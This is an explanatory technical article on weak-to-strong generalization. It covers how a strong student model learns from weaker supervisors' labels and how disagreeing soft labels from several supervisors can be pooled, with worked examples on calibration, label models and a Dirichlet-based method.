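# Combining labels from weak supervisors that disagree: soft targets, disagreement and calibration

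## How is a strong model trained on labels from weaker ones?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model (the student) trains on the predictions of a less capable one (the weak supervisor) and becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Interest in this comes from AI safety. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can do that reliably for a million lines of intricate code, and researchers expect future systems to produce work of that kind. To study the problem in advance, they use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the future system. Some use several weak supervisors, which often label the same example differently, so the student's training depends on how the researcher handles the disagreement.

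### The 2023 experiment

The standard setup comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of training compute. They converted 22 language datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They balanced the two answers so that guessing scores 50%, and split each dataset in half.

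They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on one half with the correct answers (ground truth). The weak supervisor then labelled the other half, because its answers on its own training items would have been unrealistically good. Next they fine-tuned a much larger model on those weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on ground truth to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They call that result the strong ceiling.

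The comparison yields one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR). If Pw is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, Ps that of the strong ceiling and P that of the student, then

PGR = (P − Pw) / (Ps − Pw)

If a weak supervisor scores 0.70, the ceiling is 0.90 and the student scores 0.84, the student has closed 0.14 of the 0.20 gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.70. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

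PGR is easy to misread. It is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on ground truth is small. With a gap of 0.02, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. PGR also credits the student with what it could do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a case in which the supervisor averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The student scored 65.1% untrained, 69.3% after training on the supervisor's labels and 73.8% after training on ground truth. Its PGR is 0.85, but it would have been 0.72 without any training. The paper's own measure, recovery, starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's, and is 0.48 for the same result. PGR in one paper should therefore not be compared with recovery in another.

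### Hard labels, soft labels and cross-entropy

A weak supervisor can give a hard label, which names one answer, or a soft label, which gives a probability to each possible answer, such as 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language datasets and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the move the supervisor rated most likely.

The student learns by reducing its cross-entropy with the label. Let q be the probability that the label gives to yes, and p the probability that the student gives to yes. Then

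CE = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

If q is 1, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the student towards certainty. If q is 0.8, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.50 at p = 0.8 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so a soft label teaches the student both an answer and how confident to be in it. The strength of the correction at each step depends on the slope of the loss, which is p − q when measured on the student's raw score, before the conversion to a probability.

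That slope explains why a confident wrong label does more harm than an uncertain wrong one. Suppose the right answer is yes and the student currently gives it a probability of 0.8. A weak label of 0.45 is wrong, since it leans towards no. It produces a slope of 0.35, which lowers the student's probability. A weak label of 0.05 produces a slope of 0.75, which lowers it more.

A confidently wrong label can also make the student wrong on similar examples. Suppose three questions are so alike that the student gives them all the same probability of yes, and yes is correct for each. The total loss is then lowest when that probability equals the average of the three labels. With labels of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the average is 0.60, so the student answers yes to all three, including the one its supervisor got wrong. If the 0.4 were 0.05, the average would be 0.48 and the student would get all three wrong.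 Hard labels would be 1, 1 and 0 in both cases, with an average of 0.67, so the student would get all three right. Soft labels therefore help only if the supervisor's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and they can be worse than hard labels when the supervisor is confidently wrong.

### Calibration, and two ways to measure it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time (*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, 2019). In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared networks of the time with those from a decade earlier and found the newer ones poorly calibrated. For example, a ResNet was more accurate than the older LeNet, but its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. More capable supervisors therefore do not necessarily give more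 trustworthy probabilities, although Burns and colleagues reported that the weak labels in the 2023 experiment were typically well calibrated.

The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with the larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

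Suppose a supervisor labels 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.90 and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.60 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This result depends on how the questions are grouped. If all 100 are in one group, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so ECE is only 0.04, because the overconfidence on the first 60 partly cancels the underconfidence on the other 40.

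A larger problem with ECE is that a supervisor that answers 0.5 to every question in a balanced dataset has an ECE of zero, even though its labels teach the student nothing. The Brier score distinguishes this supervisor from an informative one. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Suppose a supervisor gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on four questions, and "yes" is correct for only the first two. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.125. Answering 0.5 throughout would score 0.25. The Brier score also penalizes confident errors heavily. Giving a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 produces a squared difference of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a probability of 0.6.

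Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can rank the same systems differently. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network on a weak supervisor's internal activations to estimate the probability that each of the supervisor's labels is right, and used those estimates to filter the labels. The estimates had an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.11 on chess puzzles, and 0.03 and 0.07 on knowledge questions. The chess estimates are slightly better by ECE but clearly worse by Brier score, because the Brier score also rises when outcomes are harder to predict.

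### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Cross-entropy loss trains the student only to match its labels. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should reproduce them perfectly, mistakes included, and end with a PGR of zero. They saw part of this in their experiments, where the accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor, measured on the true labels, often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same limit, in which the gain is largest at an intermediate number of weakly labelled examples and too many can eliminate it.

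*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) tries to explain why the student can do better than its supervisor. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same sentence, and the student tends to treat neighbours alike, then copying the mistake would mean getting the neighbours wrong too. That would raise the training loss, so the student corrects the mistake. This works less well when the supervisor's errors are systematic and a whole neighbourhood carries the wrong label. Burns and colleagues deliberately built such a case by giving the supervisor a subset of the features that the student could see, so that the student could imitate it exactly. The student gained little over its supervisor.

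Their remedy for imitation was the auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student put some trust in its own answers. Write f for the student's probability of yes, w for the weak label, and h for the student's own answer hardened to 0 or 1. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

where α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms collapse into one, a cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the weak label gives yes 0.3 while the student leans towards yes, so that h is 1. At α = 0 the target is 0.3 and training pulls the student towards no. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the weak label has lost the argument. Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, which gives the student time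 to learn from the weak labels what the task is. They also set the threshold between yes and no so that half the answers in each batch came out as yes. That builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

The method rests on the student already leaning the right way. When it leans the wrong way, the same arithmetic hardens its mistake.

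### What the method achieved

The 2023 results varied widely by task. With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, PGR on the language datasets was more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred, it was usually around 10%. The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

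Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the method look more effective than it is. Their strong models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form in human-written pretraining text, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Pretraining also matters in theory. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that a student with a suitable pretrained starting point improves at first, then stalls at a level determined by the weak supervisor's bias.

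As of 2026, training on a single supervisor's labels still left most of the performance gap open on harder tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. AI agents that searched for better methods reached 0.97 on the same data. However, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain from trying one of those methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

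### Why use several supervisors

If a weak supervisor's bias limits what the strong model can learn, one response is to add supervisors with different biases. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, the first reason Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give for using several weak models is that the models' patterns of error may complement one another. If three supervisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three fail on the same questions, the vote stays at 70%. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share errors, so the vote's real accuracy probably lies between those figures.

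Their second reason is that people disagree too. A question of taste or values may have no accepted standard, and several weak models can then represent a population with several opinions. Cui and colleagues treat each weak label as one draw from that population's opinions. They train the student to predict a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities, rather than one fixed set, because a few draws give little information about the whole population.

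The two reasons imply different ideal labels. When supervisors split on a science question, at least one of them is wrong, and the ideal label is still 0 or 1. On a question of taste, a 60–40 split may itself be the correct label, and a student that became certain would have learned the wrong thing. The classification experiment by Cui and colleagues used science exam questions, so its results apply to the first reason and hardly at all to the second. In either case the student needs a single target for each answer, so if three supervisors score the same answer 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their scores must first be combined.

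## How can several weak predictions be combined into one soft label?

The rules for combining predictions differ in how much the researcher must know about the supervisors. An average requires only the predictions. Other rules also use each supervisor's accuracy, and some use how often two supervisors make the same mistake. This information can make the label more accurate, but a false assumption about the supervisors can make it less accurate than a plain average.

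### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for the same answer give a target of 1.7 / 3 = 0.57.

A researcher can end up training on this average without ever computing it. One obvious way to use several supervisors is to calculate the student's cross-entropy with each supervisor's label and then average the losses. Let p be the student's probability of yes, q_i the probability that supervisor i gives to yes, and w_i the weight on supervisor i, with the weights adding up to 1. As with the auxiliary confidence loss, the separate terms collapse into one because cross-entropy is linear in its target:

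Σ w_i CE(p, q_i) = CE(p, Q), where Q = Σ w_i q_i

Q is the linear pool, so both procedures give the student the same correction at every step. Cui and colleagues' baseline, Naive Multi-Weak, uses a weighted sum of losses, which amounts to training on a linear pool. In *Losses over Labels*, Sam and Kolter (2022) prove the same result for hard labels, where the averaged label is each answer's share of the votes.

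They also prove it for squared error, where the algebra shows what the averaging discards:

Σ w_i (p − q_i)² = (p − Q)² + Σ w_i (q_i − Q)²

The last term measures how much the supervisors disagree. It does not contain p, so it does not affect training. A student trained this way learns the same thing from labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 as from three labels of 0.57.

The linear pool doesn't require estimates of the supervisors' accuracies or correlations, so it avoids errors in those estimates. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, Neyman notes that it often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. But it can never be more confident than the most confident supervisor. If three supervisors each give a probability of 0.8 for separate reasons, the pool still gives 0.8.

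### Averaging the log-odds

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give odds of 9, 1.5 and 0.25. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the product of the odds is 9 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 3.375 and its cube root is 1.5, so the pooled probability is 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.60.

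The two pools give similar results here, but they differ much more when one supervisor is nearly certain. If the 0.2 were 0.001, the linear pool would be 0.50 and the logarithmic pool 0.19. The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to extreme scores helps when the supervisor has good evidence, as in an example from Neyman. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, another looks under bed 2, and neither sees it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The linear pool leaves bed 3 at 49.98%, although the two reports together almost prove that the monster is there. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. The same sensitivity is harmful when a weak supervisor is confidently wrong, because one extreme score can outweigh several sensible ones.

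The pools also correspond to different training losses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes the divergence from the label to the student, and with several labels its minimum is the linear pool. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average divergence in the other direction, from the pool to the experts' forecasts, a property that *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits to earlier work by Abbas. Averaging the usual losses therefore will not produce the logarithmic pool, so a researcher who wants it must compute it before training.

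Neither pool has every consistency property that one might want. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two such properties and cites a result that no pooling formula has both.

- The linear pool gives the same result whether the researcher merges possible answers before pooling or afterwards. The logarithmic pool does not. Neyman has two forecasters who give sunny, cloudy and rainy weather 60%, 36% and 4%, and 75%, 5% and 20%. Their logarithmic pool gives sunny 75%. If they first reduce the question to sunny or not sunny, the same rule gives 68%. This matters for weak-to-strong experiments, which often turn multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones.
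- The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before pooling or afterwards. The linear pool does not. Take supervisors at 0.9 and 0.5, and evidence that is four times as likely if the answer is no. Pooling linearly and then updating gives 0.37, while updating each supervisor and then pooling gives 0.45. The logarithmic pool gives 0.43 in either order.

Log-odds are also the natural unit of evidence. In Bayesian updating, a new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a claim, and the amount depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The logarithmic pool therefore averages the supervisors' evidence, which may not be the right way to combine it. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each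 puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the correct combined forecast is 2/3, which both pools give. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4, and both pools give a forecast that is too low. The usual remedy is to extremize, or push the pooled forecast away from the starting probability, and the push should be larger when the forecasters' evidence overlaps less.

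### Adding the evidence

The opposite extreme from identical evidence is independent errors, meaning that one supervisor getting a question wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. If the researcher also knows each supervisor's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each answer.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that supervisor i is right with probability r_i whichever answer is true. If the truth is yes, the probability of a particular set of votes is the product of r_i for every supervisor that voted yes and 1 − r_i for every supervisor that voted no. If the truth is no, the two factors change places. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds of yes, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

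log-odds of yes = Σ s_i ln[r_i / (1 − r_i)]

where s_i is +1 for a yes vote and −1 for a no vote. Each supervisor's weight is the log-odds of its being right. When yes and no are not equally likely beforehand, the prior log-odds of yes go into the sum as well.

Suppose supervisors A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and A votes yes while B and C vote no. If the truth is yes, these votes have probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096. If it is no, they have probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. The posterior probability of yes is therefore 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.084) = 8/15, or 0.53, while the vote share for yes is only 1/3. Adding log-odds gives the same result. The weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, so A slightly outweighs B and C together.

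The table gives the results for every way in which the three can vote.

| Votes | How often it happens | Vote share for A's answer | Posterior for A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 36% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Only C disagrees | 26% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Only B disagrees | 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 18% | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A's answer is the more probable one in every row, so the Bayesian rule's hard labels are the same as A's. They are right 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the majority vote. B and C affect only the soft label, where they change how much probability A's answer gets on each question. This improves the Brier score, which is 0.139 for the posterior, 0.158 for the vote share, and 0.160 for a label that always gives A's answer a probability of 0.8.

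Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors under these assumptions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend it to questions with K possible answers, where the weight becomes ln[(K − 1) r_i / (1 − r_i)]. A supervisor that is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight on yes-or-no questions, but a weight of 0.69 on questions with four options, where 40% is well above chance. Ai, Pan and colleagues also prove that the rule is more accurate than the best single model unless that model's weight is at least as large as all the others combined. A's weight is that large in this example, but B and C together would outweigh A if C's accuracy were 0.65 instead of 0.60.

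The same addition works for soft predictions if each supervisor's probabilities are calibrated and their evidence is independent. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 then give odds of 3.375, or a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.60 from the logarithmic pool and 0.57 from the linear pool. The results differ because the methods make different assumptions about how the supervisors' evidence overlaps.

The simplest way to estimate the accuracies is from anchors, which are examples with trusted labels. Berend and Kontorovich analyse the rule that replaces r_i with the share of anchors that supervisor i got right. This rule breaks down when there are few anchors, because a supervisor that gets ten out of ten right receives an infinite weight. For small samples they study a more cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus 0.5. With that weight, A's yes (0.3) ties with the no votes from B and C (0.2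 + 0.1).

A supervisor's accuracy can also vary between questions, which a single figure doesn't capture. Suppose that A is right 95% of the time on the easy two-thirds of questions and 50% of the time on the rest, which averages 80%. On a hard question, A's vote is then no better than a coin flip. If B and C are as accurate on hard questions as they are overall, the correct probability of yes in the worked example is 0.22 when the question is hard, but the rule still gives 0.53.

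### Learning accuracies without ground truth

A label model can estimate supervisors' accuracies from the pattern of agreement among them, which is useful because weak-to-strong training is of most interest where nobody has trusted labels. Most label models descend from a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which describes each labeller by a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each response for each true answer. The method assumes that labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compares to the naive Bayes classifier. It also assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same on every item, as *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) explains.

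Dawid and Skene fitted the model by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule and the current estimates of the accuracies to compute the probability of each answer on each example. The maximization step then treats those probabilities as fractional labels and recalculates each labeller's accuracy against them.

The three supervisors from the last example show how this works, assuming that each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no and that the data are plentiful. The first step is to treat the majority vote as the truth. A disagrees with the majority on 18% of examples, B on 20% and C on 26%, which gives first accuracy estimates of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.74. These are all too high because each supervisor's own vote helps decide the majority. With these estimates, Bayes' rule gives the majority answer a probability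 of 0.98 when all three agree, but only 0.71 when A disagrees with the other two. Recalculating the accuracies against those probabilities gives 0.78, 0.75 and 0.67. Further rounds bring them to the true values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

Supervisors can agree equally often whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong in the same pattern, so the researcher has to assume that they are better than chance on average. Two supervisors are also too few, because they yield only one agreement rate, which many pairs of accuracies could explain. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), a study of AI-generated code, had only two language models as labellers. It used 400 human annotations to set the starting values for expectation-maximization, and added prior weight to the assumption that each model is usually right.

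With three or more supervisors there is a shortcut that needs no repeated rounds. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use it in a label model called FlyingSquid. Code each label as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and do the same for the unknown truth Y. Let a_i be the mean product of supervisor i's label and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one that guesses, and it equals 2r_i − 1. Let M_ij be the mean product of the labels from supervisors i and j, which the researcher can measure without ground truth. Since Y × Y is always 1, multiplying two labels together is the same as multiplying each by Y first. If the supervisors err independently, the mean of that product is the product of the means:

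M_ij = a_i × a_j

Three supervisors give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

a_i = √(M_ij × M_ik / M_jk)

For A, B and C, the values of a are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A and B agree on 62% of examples, so M_AB = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. Similarly, M_AC = 0.12 and M_BC = 0.08. The formula gives a_A = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = √0.36 = 0.6, and it also gives 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C.

The estimate is fragile when the supervisors are weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. With 1,000 examples, chance alone typically moves M_BC by about 0.03. If M_BC comes out at 0.05 instead of 0.08, A's estimated accuracy is 0.88, and at 0.11 it is 0.76. Fu and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the fifth power of 1/a for the weakest source. With more than three sources, they compute an estimate from every valid group of three and take the mean or median. Using a single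 random group instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

The benefit of learned weights depends on the labellers. Fu and colleagues used hand-written rules and crowd workers as labellers, and compared models trained on FlyingSquid's labels with models trained on majority votes. FlyingSquid's labels raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 19.3 to 49.6 on a task of finding married couples in news articles, and by 4.0 and 1.6 points on two other benchmarks. Sam and Kolter found that Snorkel, another label model, improved the trained model's accuracy over a majority vote by 0.4 to 1.3 points on three text datasets but reduced it by 1.9 points on a dataset of YouTube comments.

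Ai and colleagues worked with language models, which makes their results more relevant to weak supervisors. They inferred the accuracies of four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, from agreement alone and applied the log-odds weights. On UltraFeedback, where the task is to choose the better of two replies, accuracy rose from 72.2% with a majority vote to 73.7%. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, it rose from 89.3% to 90.4%, but the best single model scored 91.0%. The four models disagreed on only 31% of the MMLU questions, and no combination rule could change the result on the rest. The gains were larger with weaker models, exceeding nine points in some cases. These figures measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the combined probabilities would make good soft labels.

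### Combining numerical predictions

Some supervisors give a number instead of an answer, such as a score for the quality of a reply. The standard rule for weighting these numbers goes back to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on combining two forecasts. It uses the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error.

Suppose that the supervisors' errors average zero, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which holds each supervisor's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If the weights w add up to 1, the error of the combined prediction is the weighted sum of the individual errors, and its variance is wᵀΣw. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one supervisor to another must make no difference, which requires every entry of Σw to be the same. The weights are therefore proportional to the inverse of the matrix times a vector of ones:

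w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

If supervisor D has an error variance of 1, supervisor E has a variance of 4 and their errors are uncorrelated, the weights that minimize the combined variance are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is then 0.8, which is below D's, while a plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is above it. If the covariance is 1, the weights become 1 and 0, and E adds nothing. If it is 1.6, they become 1.33 and −0.33. E's errors are then so strongly correlated with D's that E is most useful for estimating D's error, and the negative weight subtracts that estimate.

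The combined estimate can also be converted into a soft label. Suppose D estimates that reply 1 is better than reply 2 by 1.5 points, while E estimates that it is worse by 1 point. If their errors are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, with a variance of 0.8. If the errors are also normally distributed and neither reply was favoured beforehand, the soft label is 0.87, the probability that reply 1 is better.

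The same weights can improve a linear pool of probabilities. Replacing Σ with the average products of the supervisors' errors on a set of anchors gives the weights that minimize the pool's Brier score on those anchors. However, ten supervisors require estimates of 55 variances and covariances, which will be noisy with few anchors. Negative weights can also push the pool below 0 or above 1.

The formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra supervisors. If n supervisors have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the best weights are equal, and the result is as good as averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent supervisors. That number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges.

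### When supervisors share errors

Unlike the inverse-covariance weights, the log-odds rule does not allow for shared errors. Suppose A, with an accuracy of 0.8, votes yes and B, with an accuracy of 0.7, votes no. The posterior for yes is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. A copy of B that always gives the same answer adds no information, so including it should not change the posterior. But the rule multiplies by B's factors again and gives 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.098) = 0.42, so the label now favours no. A second copy lowers the posterior to 0.24.

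The logarithmic pool with equal weights divides the sum of the supervisors' log-odds by their number, n, which is right when they all have the same evidence. The Bayesian rule does not divide the sum, which is right when their evidence is independent. Most real supervisors have evidence that partly overlaps, so the correct divisor lies between 1 and n. If their log-odds follow a normal distribution with the same average strength and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the correct divisor is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.4 and the combined probability is 0.70, compared with 0.60 under the logarithmic pool and 0.77 under the Bayesian rule.

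Dependence also distorts the accuracies that a label model learns. Suppose B and C keep their accuracies but often make the same mistakes, so that they agree on 66% of examples instead of 54%. M_BC rises from 0.08 to 0.32, while A's agreement with each of them stays the same. The triplet formula then gives A an accuracy of 0.65, B 0.90 and C 0.70. A is the best supervisor but now has the lowest estimate, because it does not share the others' mistakes.

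Label models can correct for dependence when the researcher knows where it lies. FlyingSquid takes a graph from the user in which a line between two sources means that their errors are related. It then makes two changes:

1. It estimates accuracies only from groups of three sources with no such lines between them. If B and C are linked, A, B and C do not form a valid group, and the researcher needs a fourth supervisor, F, that errs independently of the rest. The groups A, B, F and A, C, F then give all the accuracies.
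2. It treats the votes of linked sources as one joint observation. For B and its copy, it would use the probability that both vote no, which is 0.3 if the truth is yes and 0.7 if it is no. The posterior in the earlier example returns to 0.63.

This correction assumes that two linked sources agree equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) works out the best way to combine votes both when this holds and when it does not. It uses the Ising model from physics, in which the probability of a set of votes depends on a term for each judge and a coupling for each pair. A positive coupling makes it more likely that both judges vote yes. If the couplings are the same for both true answers, they cancel when Bayes' rule compares yes with no. The best rule is then still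 a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for redundant judges. If the couplings differ between the two true answers, the best rule needs an extra term for each pair of votes.

In their clearest example, which is deliberately extreme, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth is, so no judge is informative alone. When the truth is yes, the judges tend to vote together, in either direction, and when it is no, they split. A near-unanimous vote on either side is therefore evidence for yes. A rule that assumes the judges are independent gets no information from these votes, however many judges there are, while the correct rule's error rate falls towards zero as judges are added. They prove a similar gap for judges that are all better than chance. It arises because a large bloc of judges sometimes agrees on the wrong answer, and the rule that assumes independence treats that bloc as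 overwhelming evidence.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that their method beat the classical rules on three real tasks, in which six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries. Six judges form 15 pairs, so if the couplings depend on the true answer, there are 30 to estimate, two per pair.

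## How does the Dirichlet-based method work, and what did it achieve?

The rules described so far combine several predictions into one probability before training. Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, which Cui and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, keeps the predictions separate and has the student predict a Dirichlet distribution, which can express both how probable an answer is and how uncertain that probability is. The method raised accuracy on two question-answering datasets, but only when combined with the confidence loss. Only the average of the supervisors' labels affects its training.

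### What the student predicts

The student outputs a positive number α_k for each answer k, where an ordinary classifier would output a probability. These numbers are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. The mean probability of answer k is α_k / α_0, where α_0 is the sum of the parameters. This sum is the distribution's strength, which determines how tightly it clusters around the mean.

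On a yes-or-no question, Dirichlet parameters of 8 for yes and 2 for no give yes a mean probability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Parameters of 80 and 20 give the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.04. A true probability of 0.6 is plausible under the first distribution but almost impossible under the second.

The Dirichlet-based method is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know and should shrink as the model learns. Dirichlet parameters of 50 and 50 represent a firm estimate that opinion is evenly split, whereas parameters of 1 and 1 make every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. An ordinary classifier would output 0.5 in both cases.

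Training a network to output these parameters directly is called evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in 2018. The network usually outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each answer, and α_k is that evidence plus 1. A student that outputs zero evidence for both answers therefore has parameters of 1 and 1.

### The loss, step by step

Cui and colleagues treat each weak label as the result of two random draws. The first draw takes a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, and the second takes an answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the probability that the label is k equals the Dirichlet mean, α_k / α_0. The negative logarithm of that probability is the first part of the loss:

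NLL_k = ln α_0 − ln α_k

With parameters of 8 and 2, the loss is ln 10 − ln 8 = 0.22 for a yes label and ln 10 − ln 2 = 1.61 for a no label.

The second part penalizes misleading evidence, which is evidence for any answer other than the labelled one. It sets the labelled answer's parameter to 1, leaves the other parameters as they are, and takes the KL divergence from the resulting distribution to the flat one, whose parameters are all 1. If there are two answers and the unlabelled one has parameter b, this is

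KL = ln b − 1 + 1/b

The penalty is 0 when b is 1, 0.19 when b is 2 and 1.20 when b is 8. It is weighted by a coefficient c, which starts low and rises during training so that the penalty does not stop the student from exploring early on.

The supervisors' confidence enters as a weight on these losses. A supervisor that gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1 contributes 0.9 times the loss for a yes label plus 0.1 times the loss for a no label. If q_ik is the probability that supervisor i gives to answer k, and w_i is the weight on supervisor i, the total is

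L = Σ_i w_i Σ_k q_ik (NLL_k + c × KL_k)

Finally, the student's own answer counts as another label with weight γ, as in the confidence loss from the 2023 experiment, and the weak labels share the remaining 1 − γ.

### Why disagreement does not set the strength

The argument for predicting a Dirichlet was that a few labels are a small sample of a population's opinions. A short derivation shows that the loss does not make the student less certain of its estimate when those labels disagree, although that would be natural.

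The first part of the loss depends on the student's parameters only through the ratio α_k / α_0. Multiplying every parameter by ten changes nothing. Summed over the supervisors, with weights that add up to 1, it becomes

−Σ_k Q_k ln(α_k / α_0), where Q_k = Σ_i w_i q_ik

This is the cross-entropy between the linear pool and the Dirichlet mean, the same loss that the Naive Multi-Weak baseline uses. It trains the mean but does not determine the strength.

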